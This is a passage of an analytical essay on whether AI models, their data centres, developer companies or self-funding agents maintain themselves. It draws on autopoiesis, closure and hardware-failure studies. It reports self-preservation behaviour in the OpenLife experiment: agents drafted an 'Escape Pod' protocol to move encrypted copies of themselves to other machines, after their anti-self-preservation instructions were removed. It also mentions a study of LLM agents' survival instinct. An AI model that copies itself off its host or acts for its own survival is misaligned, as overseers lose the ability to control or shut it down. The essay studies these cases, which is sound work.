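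This verdict holds despite their difficulty in saying what the system is, because neither the input, the network nor the hardware sustains itself. They add that it makes no difference to the hardware whether it is processing anything at all.

The better of their reasons is that a model's activity has no part in keeping it in existence. Reliance on outside help is a weaker reason, because it does not disqualify the hospital patient. The better reason holds for a deployed model with fixed weights, but it needs qualifying for training. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how developers have models write examples of reasoning and then train models on them. A model's activity can therefore shape its successor's weights, although the developer organises the process.

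Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, is much more favourable to the models. He compares them with five families of definitions of life. Under the thermodynamic definition, life maintains its order by consuming free energy, the energy available to do work. He finds the models "not so different from organisms" in this respect, because they need energy and an environment, and training turns electricity into the order of a trained network. He also thinks they come close to autopoiesis, since language models already write code and training data for other models, although they do not build the files that enclose them.

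The thermodynamic comparison does not distinguish making order from maintaining it. A kiln uses a lot of energy to turn clay into a pot, and the pot then keeps its shape for centuries without any. Training similarly uses energy to create the order in a model's weights, but a trained model on a disk needs none to preserve it. Weights in DRAM fit the definition better because they need a constant supply of energy, but the refresh circuits maintain their order, rather than the weights themselves.

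Hintze's reply to the charge of dependence is stronger. He considers the objection that a language model is not self-sustaining because it relies on machines and code it did not make, and answers that no known organism meets that standard. People need essential amino acids from their food and a mate to reproduce, and viruses need a host for their entire metabolism. This fits the account of closure, but his reply is about reproduction under a Darwinian definition of life, under which a thing is alive if it makes copies that vary and evolve. A thing can do that without maintaining itself. A virus particle doesn't repair itself outside its host, and inside the host it relies on the cell's machinery.

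Answering an objection to the idea that a model maintains itself is not evidence that it does. A museum painting also needs a suitable environment, and the deployed model is more like the painting than like an organism in what it does for its own upkeep.

Hintze's experiment provides a better example than his argument. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as his coding assistant, wrote a program of 1,791 bytes, which he calls a genome. The program trains a small network of about 1.2 million weights to reproduce the program's own text. An environment that Hintze calls the box runs the program, prompts the trained network for a new copy of the text, and then runs that copy. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 copies were exact. The other copies contained errors and did not work.

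In the test of continued help, the box would keep running while this line of networks stopped producing text. The trained files would remain, but there would be no further generations. The lineage therefore depends on what its members do in a way that a commercial chatbot does not. The lineage also carries a little information about its surroundings. The box looks for a trained network under the file name "offspring.model", and a copy with an error in that name had no descendants.

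This supports premises 1 and 2 to some extent, but only for the lineage, not for any one network. It does not help much with premise 4, because the networks have learned only the text of their own genome. Large models do not persist in this way at present. Hintze found that teaching a successor from a large model's own output is technically and economically infeasible for now.

### Who keeps the machines running

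A candidate system that includes the serving infrastructure as well as the model contains the refresh circuits, power supplies and cooling. It might seem to satisfy premise 1 more easily than the model alone, because more of the upkeep happens inside its boundary. That upkeep is considerable because large collections of AI chips fail often.

Most of the detailed records come from training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Meta's training run on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Roughly 78% were due to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a later run on about 32,000 chips, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, again 78% of them due to hardware. If each server holds eight chips, as is common, that is about nine interruptions a day.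 The Llama 3 run had nearly 4 per 1,000 servers per day, so reliability seems to have improved, unless the two papers count interruptions differently.

Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 chips. At the rate in the 2026 log, a cluster of that size would fail about every 50 minutes. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's finding that 2–5% of its hardware failed each month, and that many of these failures needed repair by the manufacturer.

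Sources agree less about which parts fail. In the 2026 log, the fast memory that holds the weights caused 22.9% of unexpected interruptions, more than any other single cause. But Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that memory errors were more than 30 times rarer than errors in the rest of the chip, based on two and a half years of data from Delta, a large American research computer. Delta has several generations of chips, which may explain part of the difference. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that memory errors are 3.2 times as frequent on the H100 chip as on its predecessor, the A100.

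These rates do not apply directly to a chatbot. In training, thousands of chips work in step, so one failure can stop them all. A chatbot service runs many separate copies of a model, and a failure stops only the group of chips that holds one copy. But LUMEN notes that services use the same kinds of chips and connections, so they are exposed to the same faults. Services also have their own problems. According to GhostServe, a Microsoft study of 156 serious incidents traced about 60% to the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and runs the model.

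Software does some of the repair. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes a commercial service in which Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing clusters of computers, runs the models, while another program uses health checks and spare capacity to decide which servers receive requests. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) mentions C4, a system for training that detects faulty components and starts recovery automatically.

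People do the rest of the maintenance, at least in the recorded cases. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run with four spare servers beside the sixty in use. Hardware problems arose almost every week, and when a server failed, the team swapped in a spare and restarted training from the latest saved copy. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that staff had to resubmit the job by hand after every error. Cui estimates that large systems would need 5–20% more machines than they use to cope with chip failures, and K2's four spares are within that range.

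The table sets out who or what does each kind of upkeep for a typical hosted model.

| Task | What does it | Whether the model's output contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying power | Electricity companies or generators on the site; power supplies in the servers | No |
| Removing heat | Pumps, liquid coolant and heat exchangers, with their controllers | No |
| Refreshing memory | Circuits in and beside the memory chips | No, although reading the weights recharges some cells |
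| Replacing failed chips | Software takes the server out of use; technicians or the manufacturer repair it | No |
| Restarting failed software | Cluster-management programs, and engineers when these fail | At most as a sign that the process is still working |
| Security | Staff who control access and install updates, with automatic tools | Only if staff use the model for this work |

A health check may work by sending the model a short prompt. If the model replies properly, the software leaves the process running, and if it doesn't reply, the software restarts it. The model's output therefore affects its upkeep, but only as a signal that the software acts on, much as a nurse acts on a patient's pulse to keep the patient alive. The patient's heartbeat also keeps the blood moving, whereas the model's reply does nothing for the server except pass the check.

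The model can take part more directly in security and other software work, since staff may ask it to look for flaws or write a fix. Whether this counts as self-maintenance depends on the company that assigns the task and installs the result.

### Whether the data centre maintains itself

The machines as a whole fail the test of continued help. If the technicians and the power company carried on but every computer in the building stopped working, the chips would last at least as long as before, and probably longer, because heat and use wear them out. Their activity creates most of the need for upkeep. The cooling system protects them from heat, but neither it nor the chips make replacement parts.

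The software has a better claim to maintaining itself. If a cluster manager restarts the storage program whenever it crashes, and the storage program keeps several copies of the cluster manager's files and replaces any damaged ones, then each program steers a process that restores the other. Over a few hours, and if we take the hardware as given, the two programs could meet Montévil and Mossio's conditions for closure. They still depend on outside hardware, but so does the woman in intensive care, who needs a ventilator.

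The comparison is limited because her cells build the tissue they consist of, while the programs only restore patterns in factory-made hardware. If nobody replaced the chips as they failed over several years, the programs would disappear too. Still, a defender of premise 1 can reasonably say that some data-centre software maintains itself for short periods.

The AI model does not belong to this closed set. One program restarts it and the other preserves its weights, so it depends on both, but neither depends on it. In Montévil and Mossio's illustrative network, a constraint with this one-way dependence falls outside the system. Drawing a wider boundary around the model and the machines does not give the model a part in the upkeep.

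### Running another model on the same machines

One way to check this is to ask what would change if the machines ran a different model. Electricity use would probably change, since it depends on the size of the model, the hardware, the length of the answers and the number of prompts that a server processes together. The weights alone determine it only loosely. Elsworth and colleagues compare two earlier studies of the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. One study found about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour and the other about 3,600.

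The upkeep would stay the same. The power company would still deliver electricity, pumps would carry away heat, refresh circuits would recharge whatever bits were in memory, and technicians would replace broken chips regardless of which model had run on them. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* describes a service that already runs language, vision and speech models on one platform.

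A replaceable part can still contribute to the system it belongs to. A surgeon can replace a patient's heart with a donor's, but the old heart was still keeping the patient alive, because the body needs some working heart. Whether a model contributes to its data centre in the same way depends on whether the machines there need any working model at all.

Suppose someone replaced the model's weights with random numbers of the same size and format. The chips would perform the same arithmetic for each piece of text and use about the same energy. The software would restart the process if it crashed, and the storage system would protect the file of random numbers just as it had protected the trained weights. The answers would be nonsense, but the physical upkeep of the machines does not depend on whether the answers make sense.

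A more demanding health check could catch the problem by comparing an answer with a correct one, but somebody would have to choose the question and decide which answers were acceptable. Real cases of hidden damage suggest how much this human work matters. In the 2026 log of 32,000 chips, 37 interruptions came from numerical faults such as silently corrupted data. The team found some of these faults only when it evaluated the model. People often took several hours, and sometimes days, to find the causes, and they eventually traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers.

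Premise 1 is therefore false of the stored model and the running model, and only partly and briefly true of the data centre. Even where it is true, the machines persist in the same way whether the network has learned a lot or nothing, so their persistence cannot be evidence of what it has learned. A data centre full of random weights would eventually fail, but only after customers complained or stopped paying and someone decided not to replace broken chips.

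## The developer company and the suppliers behind it

The people who decide whether to replace broken chips work for the developer or for firms that it pays. The company therefore seems a better candidate for a system that maintains itself than its model or its machines. Over twenty years it can replace its staff, its equipment and everything it sells and still be the same company, much as an animal replaces its cells.

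The British management theorist Stafford Beer wrote in 1975, in a passage quoted in *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems*, that any cohesive social institution is autopoietic "because it survives". Survival alone doesn't show that an institution is autopoietic, since a rock survives too. Beer also wrote that an institution's methods of survival meet the criteria for autopoiesis, and this is the claim that needs checking.

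### Companies as chains of decisions

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann worked out in detail how an organisation could produce itself. *The Communicative Constitution of the World* (Grothe-Hammer, 2022) explains that Luhmann held that social systems consist of communications. A communication takes place when one person utters something and another recognises it as an utterance with some content, even if the listener misunderstands it. An organisation consists of decisions, which are communications that express a choice together with the alternatives it rejects, such as "We are hiring candidate A and not candidate B."

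An organisation produces itself because each decision calls for more decisions. If the board of an AI developer decides to train a larger model, managers must then decide how many chips to rent, which data to buy and whom to hire. A manager can reject the plan only by making another decision, and if she ignores it, her colleagues can treat that as a decision too. Some decisions also become premises for later ones. Luhmann's main examples are lines of reporting, rules and goals, and the choice of people for particular posts.

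Luhmann places people in the organisation's environment, along with its buildings and computers, even though communication needs at least two people. This makes his theory hard to combine with premise 1 of the persistence argument, which concerns energy, because the employees' bodies and the company's machines use energy but are outside the system.

Francisco Varela, one of the originators of autopoiesis, objected to applying the idea to institutions. Whitaker (1995) collects his statements on the subject in *The Observer*. Varela kept to the original test, which requires a system to produce components and have a boundary. He argued that social systems have no equivalent of a cell's membrane and that it is "very farfetched" to describe social interactions as the production of components. He allowed that a social system might be autonomous, a wider term for systems whose interactions keep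 regenerating the same network of interactions. Instructions and agreements could regenerate such a network without producing anything physical.

Bednarz, a supporter of Luhmann, replied that the objection confuses two domains, and that if an organisation's components are communications, it does produce them, even though it does not produce people. Radosavljevic (2008), in *Autopoiesis vs. social autopoiesis*, similarly concludes that firms are autopoietic in a "communicative space", though in a way closely connected to the physical self-production of their employees. According to *Social Autopoiesis?* (2014), an organisation made up of physical agents cannot be autopoietic, but some organisations might be if we regard them as consisting of processes in an abstract space.

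Bednarz's reply is consistent, but it does not help the persistence argument, which starts from energy and repair. Varela's test is the right one for that argument, because a company could be autopoietic in a space of communications while someone else did all the physical work that keeps it going.

The sociologist Peter Hejl, whose work Whitaker also describes, pointed out another difference between companies and organisms. Unlike the cells in an organism, people can belong to several social systems at once and can leave them. An engineer at an AI developer may also belong to a family and a chess club, and she may leave to join a competitor.

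### Language models in Luhmann's theory

Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, apply Luhmann's theory to language models. They do not require an autopoietic system to have a boundary in space, because consciousness and the economy have none. They still conclude that a data centre or a working neural network is allopoietic, because others build it, it relies on inputs from outside, and it cannot reproduce its own components.

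They also argue that language models lack what Luhmann called re-entry, in which a system uses the distinction between itself and its environment within its own operations. A model may write "Is this step correct?", but in their view the sentence is only a plausible continuation of the text. This part of their case is weaker, because a model that writes such a question and then corrects its answer has influenced its own later output, which they grant is a rudimentary form of self-reference. Premise 1 does not require re-entry, however. As they note, an immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from invaders without observing itself doing so.

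Other writers have called technology as a whole, or ChatGPT as a part of it, autopoietic. Zönnchen and colleagues find this use of the word more metaphorical than systematic, but they describe one real loop in which programs help build other programs. Programmers write code, software translates it into instructions for the machine, and the resulting program may be a better translator. But they point out that people still write the code. In a footnote, they mention that language models now write some of it too, and set this complication aside.

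Roth and Lien, in *Romancing the programmes*, place the model inside the company. They accept that language models may not be autopoietic, but suggest treating them as decision programmes, Luhmann's term for the rules and goals that determine which decisions an organisation can make. They compare the models to a lender's credit-scoring program, whose results other firms anticipate when they write their own rules. Part of their evidence is a conversation in which ChatGPT and Gemini both agreed that they were allopoietic. This shows that the models had learned some systems theory, but it is poor evidence of whether they are allopoietic.

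The suggestion is useful because it separates two jobs a model can do for its developer. If the developer lets the model approve or reject changes to its software, the model shapes the company's decisions directly. If the developer only sells the model's answers, the model contributes through the revenue from those answers.

### The loop from revenue to the next model

Closure of constraints suits a company better than autopoiesis, because it requires no physical boundary. Since Mossio and Bich doubt that closure exists outside biology, an AI developer is a demanding test case. Its activity runs in a loop:

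1. The weights determine the answers, and customers pay for them.
2. Finance staff direct the money to wages, rent, electricity and chips.
3. Managers recruit researchers and engineers and organise their work.
4. Engineers keep the model running.
5. Researchers train the next set of weights, which the company then sells access to.

The weights play much the same role for the company as lactase does for a bacterium that lives on lactose, because they bring in the money the company uses to keep its staff. Money does not count as a constraint, because the company uses it up.

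Over a few years, the weights, the technical staff, the managers and the finance staff form a closed set. The weights depend directly on the researchers who train them, and the technical staff depend directly on the managers who recruit them. The managers depend on the finance staff who pay them, and the finance staff depend on the managers who appoint them. All the staff depend indirectly on the weights, through revenue. These dependencies satisfy the first two conditions for closure. The third condition is that the set cannot be divided into two sets that are each closed. The managers and finance staff might form a closed pair, but the weights and the technical staff could not, because neither recruits or pays the technical staff.

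The developer company maintains itself in a weaker sense than a cell does. A cell makes its own enzymes, whereas a company hires people whom others raised and educated, and whose bodies repair themselves. The company maintains the model's weights and an arrangement of jobs, skills and rules. Much of the rest of the maintenance loop also depends on other firms.

| Link in the loop | Who or what carries it out | Inside the company? |
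|---|---|---|
| Turning prompts into answers | The weights, running on chips | The weights are inside; the chips often are not |
| Paying for the answers | Customers | No |
| Covering any losses | Investors and lenders | No |
| Paying wages and bills | Finance staff, through banks | Mostly |
| Generating electricity | Electricity companies, or generators on the site | Usually not |
| Making chips | Chip designers and factories | No, although some developers help to design their own |
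| Installing and repairing chips | The developer's technicians or a cloud provider, a firm that rents out computers | Depends on who owns the machines |
| Recruiting and organising staff | Managers | Yes |
| Training the next model | Researchers and engineers, with help from existing models | Yes, apart from the chips |

The company can buy electricity and still count as maintaining itself, just as a plant can while needing sunlight. Buying chips is different because chips are working parts that wear out, and the company cannot make new ones. In this respect it resembles a patient who needs regular transfusions, since her body does most of its own upkeep but some of her blood is made by other people's bodies.

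In the test of continued help, the electricity company, the chip makers and the banks would keep working while everyone at the developer stopped. The developer would soon stop existing, because nobody would pay the bills, train a new model or answer the regulator's letters. The company's own activity therefore helps to maintain it, which was not true of the stored or running model.

What the network has learned affects how long the company lasts. If the weights were replaced with random numbers, the physical upkeep of a data centre would not change, but the company would lose its customers, and then the money for its staff and chips.

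Investors can delay this effect for a long time. A developer that spends $15 billion a year, earns $10 billion and has $10 billion in the bank can cover its losses for two years without new investment. If its customers also leave, the money lasts eight months. But if investors cover the whole $15 billion every year, the company can go on indefinitely with no customers.

A defender of premise 1 can reply that investors are like parents, who feed a child for years while its cells maintain themselves. Investors also respond to what the company's models can do, so the weights help bring in this money too. The reply works for a company whose investors expect good models to make it profitable. It works less well for one that a government or a billionaire supports regardless of results, because its survival depends on the sponsor's wishes rather than its own work.

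### How much of the loop the models carry out

Models now do some of the work in at least one part of the loop, writing software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that Claude now writes most of the company's new code.

If the account is right, "people write the code" is no longer a sufficient answer, and the complication that Zönnchen and colleagues set aside is now the usual case at Anthropic. The company sells Claude and also uses it to make its next products.

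However, the share of code written does not measure the share of upkeep done, because someone also has to decide what the code should do, check it and take responsibility for it. A program can also grow longer without becoming more useful.

Such a count also mixes code that keeps an existing service running with code for new features or experiments. Measuring maintenance would require knowing how many failures the model's code prevents or repairs, and how long the service would last without that code.

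A high share also does not show that the company depends on the model's help. Anthropic existed before Claude did, so it did not need this help at first. It may come to need it if it hires fewer programmers or builds systems that its staff cannot understand well without the model. The company could test this by withdrawing the model from its own staff for several months while still selling it to customers. If the company managed with slower progress, the model's coding would be useful to the loop but not essential.

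A model that helps to train its successor does not maintain itself by doing so. The code that Claude writes may improve the next Claude, but it does not repair the weights of the current one, which the company may retire when the new one is ready. As with the lineage of small networks in Hintze's experiment, any self-maintenance belongs to the series together with whatever keeps it going, which here is the company.

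### Rented computers, published weights and absent developers

Many developers rent some or all of their computing from cloud providers. If a developer owns no machines, the chips that run its model are outside the company. The company can still maintain itself, as a restaurant can in a rented building. But the developer then owns the weights while the model runs on another firm's machines, so the model with its serving infrastructure is no longer a smaller unit within the company.

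Under closure, the rented machines can be counted as part of the system if they depend on the developer as well as support it. If the provider could rent the same chips to someone else the next day, they do not depend on the developer and are an outside support, like the ventilator in intensive care. If the provider built the data centre for this one customer and could not afford to repair it without the rent, the data centre and the developer depend on each other, which is a reason to include the data centre. Two identical data centres could therefore be classified differently because of their contracts.

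An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for others to download. Suppose a hospital saves its doctors time by using such a model to summarise patients' notes, a small firm earns revenue by selling access to it, and a student runs it on a laptop. The developer may earn nothing from any of these uses. The model doesn't belong to a single self-maintaining system, because the same weights help both the hospital and the firm to continue, while the student's copy doesn't help to maintain anyone.

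A model can also remain available after its developer is gone. BigScience, a temporary collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained a language model called BLOOM on a public supercomputer in France and released it in 2022. The project then ended, but the hosting company Hugging Face, which had helped organise it, kept the weights online. More often, the developer withdraws a model and stays in business by selling a newer one. Maintaining a company is therefore different from maintaining its model, even though each benefits the other.

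A snail and its shell have a similar relationship. The snail builds and repairs the shell, and the shell helps keep the snail alive, so there is a good case for counting it as part of the living system. After the snail dies, the shell can last for years without repair, and a hermit crab may move into it, but the shell never maintains itself, whether the snail is alive or dead.

### From the suppliers to the whole technical economy

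Widening the system to include suppliers fills some gaps in the developer's loop, such as chip production, but those suppliers also depend on other companies. A chip factory needs machines from a few specialised manufacturers, very pure silicon and a great deal of water and electricity, and each of its suppliers has suppliers of its own. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC's most advanced equipment comes from ASML in the Netherlands.

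These links eventually lead to what the geologist Peter Haff calls the technosphere. *Differentiating the Concepts of Biosphere, Technosphere, and Technobiosphere* summarises it as all human-built artefacts on the Earth's surface and the people and institutions that manage them. It uses energy, mostly from fossil fuels, to construct and maintain order. In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) describes it as undesigned and autonomous, and as consuming energy at an increasing rate.

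The technosphere more plausibly has closure than a single company does, because it contains the mechanics, the chip factories and the power stations. Two of the six rules in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (2014) describe how people and the technosphere depend on each other. The rule of performance is that most people must do some work that supports the technosphere's metabolism, and the rule of provision is that the technosphere must provide for them. For example, a power station needs engineers, and engineers in a modern city need electricity, piped water and food delivered by lorry.

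In *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022) call the present technosphere immature because it draws on the rest of the Earth in ways that could eventually make its own existence impossible. A mature technosphere, in their account, would help keep the planet in a state that allowed the technosphere to continue. Globaia's summary of their work includes semantic information and autopoiesis among the properties of a planetary intelligence. The University of Rochester reports that the researchers call the work a thought experiment, so it does not measure whether the technosphere maintains itself.

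Closure permits outside supplies, as when an animal eats grass it does not replace, so burning fossil fuel does not settle whether the technosphere maintains itself either. The stronger objection is that the technosphere's waste changes the climate its farms, cities and power stations were designed for. Whether this matters depends on the timescale. Over the past fifty years the technosphere has repaired and extended itself, despite wars and financial crises. Over the next thousand it may have to change its source of energy, which a candle flame can't do when its wax runs out.

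The chain of dependence extends beyond the technosphere. *The Symbiotic Technobiosphere* notes that the technosphere relies on the biosphere, the living part of the planet, for oxygen, fresh water and the breakdown of organic matter. It also argues that the biosphere is coming to depend on a working technosphere. If so, there is reason to treat the two as a single system whose main outside supply is sunlight.

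### A place to stop, and the cost of going further

If S had to include everything it depends on, it would have to include the sun, and so would a bacterium. Closure avoids this result because it admits only things that both support the rest of the system and depend on it. The sun supports the bacterium but doesn't depend on it. Closure therefore gives a principled reason to draw the boundary in a particular place, which isn't always the widest one possible. Closed systems can also sit inside one another, as cells do inside an animal, so a company and the technosphere might both qualify.

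In an economy, however, dependence is a matter of degree. Suppose that a developer provides 60% of its cloud provider's income, 15% of its chip maker's and 1% of its electricity company's. If a supplier belongs to the system only when it gets more than half of its income from the developer, only the cloud provider belongs. If 10% is enough, the chip maker belongs too. Even accurate figures for real firms would not determine which threshold is right. Another possible test is whether each supplier would fail without the developer, but the answer would depend on the timescale and on how easily the supplier could find other customers.

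Drawing the system's boundary more widely makes premise 1 more plausible, but it makes any one neural network less important to the system. A company with a single product may fail if its model stops working, but the technosphere would barely be affected. It grew for two centuries before anyone trained a large language model, and whatever information it needed was in people's heads, libraries, engineering drawings and prices. If the technosphere must model its surroundings, it can evidently do so without this kind of AI.

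Moving the boundary outward also changes what counts as the environment. A developer's customers are part of its environment, so a model that has learned what programmers want carries information about something outside the company. In the technosphere, programmers and their software are internal, and the environment consists of things like the weather, the oceans, ore deposits and the sun. A language model has learned something about these too, because people write about them, but much of what it has learned concerns people, their languages and the things they make. The larger the self-maintaining system, the more of the language model's knowledge is about the system itself and the less is about the environment, which a persistence argument requires the system to model.

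## AI agents that must pay their own running costs

An AI agent that has to earn the money for its own computing is a much smaller candidate for the self-maintaining system than a company or the technosphere. One model does most of the agent's reasoning, so if the agent maintained itself, this would presumably be largely due to the model. The agent would also need information about its surroundings to find customers.

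*From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models and artificial life, reports that researchers often consider it out of reach for digital agents to manage their own supply of matter and energy. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents blockchain accounts, treats the obstacle as mainly financial. It describes agents that pay their operating costs from their own revenue as capable of "self-maintenance".

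Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, say when an agent funds itself. Over some chosen period,

expected revenue ≥ model calls + tools + rented computers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

They add that an agent that meets this condition may still depend on a single host, and shutting down that host can stop the agent even if it has plenty of money. In April 2026 they found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. They cite a report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, but that revenue may not have covered its costs.

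An agent that covers its running costs does not necessarily maintain itself. A driverless taxi could earn enough in fares to pay for its electricity and its mechanic, but the mechanic would still do the upkeep, and would do the same for any other taxi whose bill was paid. Whether an agent maintains itself depends on what it does besides paying.

### The OpenLife experiment

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six language-model agents that ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. A scheduler wakes each agent at intervals. The model remembers nothing from earlier sessions, so the software gives it text files that describe who the agent is and how it should act. The agent can then read messages, search its stored memories, publish essays or write code. Background processes turn recent events into short statements, and a language model judges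 how the statements are related and links them. After about ten weeks, the main memory network of the first agent, sami, had 2,690 items and 10,210 links. Other processes help the agent revise the files it will receive when it next wakes.

The researchers gave the agents no fixed task. Each call to a model reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead. The agents started with $600, and none earned enough to keep running before the money ran out. The researchers blame the agents' software, which was not yet good enough for sustained work without instructions, and the internet's phone checks and tests for human users, which blocked agents from most ways of earning. On 9 May the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day.

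About five weeks later, a stranger paid $5 for a book of sami's essays. This was the first income any of the agents earned outside tasks set by the researchers. At $15 a day, it would cover eight hours of running costs.

The agents responded to the shortage of money. At first, sami woke every five minutes, and waking and going back to sleep used up most of its daily budget overnight. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it rewrote its self-description as a message to the next session. The agents also moved from posting in bulk to writing things that only they could write. Together they drew up an "Escape Pod" protocol, under which an encrypted copy of an agent may move to another machine once the others agree that its host is dead. This is the closest any of them came to arranging its own repair, but Masumori and colleagues describe no case of an agent moving this way.

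In a more recent post on sami's blog, *108 Days* still reports one sale. *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me* (sami, 2026) describes a second paper, with data up to 14 July, by which time the agent had written 295 essays using the same model as before. The blog is less reliable about money. It gives total spending as $870 after 58 days and $2,370 after 79, which are exactly $15 × 58 and $30 × 79, so the totals look calculated from a daily rate rather than taken from bills. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* also mentions $50 from an early client, which the researchers' paper does not. Even with the $50, the agent earned only a small fraction of what it cost.

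### How much the researchers did

The experiment had no control group, such as six similar agents with unlimited money, so it cannot show which behaviour the budget caused. The researchers created accounts for the agents and repaired failures. They also added tools and processes during the run, often at the agents' request. A seventh agent, kei, changed the code and settings under human supervision.

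The researchers also changed the agents' instructions. The original software came with instructions saying that the agents had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed this and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents then did much more without prompting, but Masumori and colleagues accept that they cannot separate this increase from the effect of the new wording. The researchers also did not hide the project's purpose from the agents. In an article about its first days, sami says that its official birthday, in 1987, refers to the first International Conference on Artificial Life. In *What It's Like to Read a Paper About Yourself*, sami says that it is both a subject of the second paper and one of its six authors.

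The researchers reply that one can study self-maintenance only in a system that is free to change, and that agents cannot yet obtain accounts or wallets without human help. This is a fair defence of a proof of concept. But the human repairs are a bigger problem for premise 1 of the persistence argument, which is about who does the upkeep, than for claims about the agents' behaviour. The researchers claim neither closure nor autopoiesis. When sami submitted its own paper to a conference, the reviewers objected that others funded its energy budget, and sami conceded the point in *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*.

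The allowance further weakened the link between work and survival. After 9 May, an agent that published only random digits would have received the same $15 a day, at least until the researchers decided to stop it. Running out of money also became less serious. In *What $15 a Day Buys You*, sami explains that if it overspends, it stops until the budget resets at 7 a.m. Even before the allowance, "death" meant that the model calls stopped while the files stayed on a disk. Unlike an animal that had starved to death, the agent could have been revived by anyone who added money.

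### What the agent rewrites and what it rents

Five of the six agents used models that ran on outside companies' machines. Two used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The sixth, nyx, used a local copy of Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google. The table shows who maintains each part of such an agent, and which parts would depend on its earnings if it paid all its own costs.

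| Part | Who writes or maintains it | Whether it would depend on the agent's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memories | The agent's background processes | Yes |
| Self-description and rules for acting | The agent, with suggestions from those processes | Yes |
| Scripts and tools | The agent, kei and the researchers | Partly |
| Accounts and host machine | The researchers and outside firms | Partly |
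| Commercial model | Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | Hardly at all, because it has many other customers |
| Local copy of Gemma (nyx only) | Google trained it; the owner of the machine stores it | The copy would, but what it has learned would not |

The agents learned by editing text while their models' weights stayed fixed. Masumori and colleagues designed the self-description and rules to work with any model, so an agent could in principle switch suppliers and keep its files. In the second paper, sami calls the file it leaves for its next session "a letter I wrote to a stranger who happens to share my name".

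There is some evidence that each agent's character depended on more than its model. The researchers measured how easily one could tell the agents apart by what they wrote unprompted. This was almost impossible in early April but much easier by mid-May. If each agent kept the same model throughout, the change must have come from its memory, software or experiences.

### If an agent did pay its way

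Suppose an agent earned $20 a day, spent $15 on model calls and $2 on a rented machine, and saved the rest. If it stopped doing useful work, it would lose its income, and the model calls would stop once its savings ran out. The agent's own activity would therefore help to keep it running, which is not true of a chatbot.

The files might qualify as a small self-maintaining system. The agent's rules determine which scripts it writes, the scripts deliver work to customers, and records of past sales help the agent revise the rules. Files do not wear out on a disk, but their contents go out of date. For example, a rule to publish on a particular site is useless once that site bans the agent. Revising the files is therefore a kind of upkeep. Over a few months the files might form a set with closure, much like two data-centre programs that restore each other. The set would still depend on the model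 and the host machine, which are outside it.

In that case, the persistence argument would apply to the representations in the agent's memory. One cluster in sami's memory is labelled "Monetization Dead Ends", and an agent would need that kind of information to stay in business. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling test could show whether the information mattered to the agent's persistence. If someone swapped the memories of two agents with different customers, each would offer its work to the wrong people, and both would probably earn less.

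Memory would also affect the agent's costs. Masumori and colleagues compared ways of answering twelve questions from sami's files. Following links between memories used an average of 721 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, while giving the model an index of the whole memory used 20,226, about 28 times as many. A language model acting as judge rated the answers from the index slightly less relevant. Twelve questions are too few to settle which method is better, but an agent that pays for every token has a financial reason to organise its memory well.

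The commercial model would matter too, because an agent whose model had random weights would earn nothing. But sami's survival would not explain what Claude Sonnet 4.6 has learned. Anthropic trained the model before sami used it and offers it to many other customers. Because the weights do not depend on the agent they support, they fall outside any set with closure that includes the agent's files.

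The agent's general knowledge of language is in the model's weights, while its knowledge of its own customers is in the files. This is true even though a model wrote the files and is needed to read them. Similarly, a shopkeeper has to be able to read to use her notebook, but her record of who owes her money is in the notebook, not in what she learned at school.

The case of nyx is closer, because its weights are on a local machine. If nyx paid for the machine and its electricity, this copy of the weights would both support nyx's work and depend on its earnings. That would be a good reason to count the copy as part of the self-maintaining system, so the network would be inside S. But nyx's survival could explain only why this copy still exists. It could not explain what the copy has learned, because nyx does not alter the weights, and every other copy of the same version of Gemma has the same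 learned representations, even one that has never earned anything.

This would change if an agent retrained its model on its own experience, or tried several models and kept the one that earned the most. What the model had learned would then depend partly on what had kept the agent running. None of the six agents did this. The only agent on a local model, nyx, ran out of money like the others, so its results do not help much. It was also on the edge of the agents' social network, but with only one such agent, there is no way to tell whether the local model was the reason.

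### Acting to survive

Language models can act as if they want to survive even when nothing they need is at stake. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents based on eight models in a simulated 30-by-30 grid. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gained 50 from food, and died if it ran out. The agents were told these rules and that they could share energy or kill others to take theirs, but they were not told to survive.

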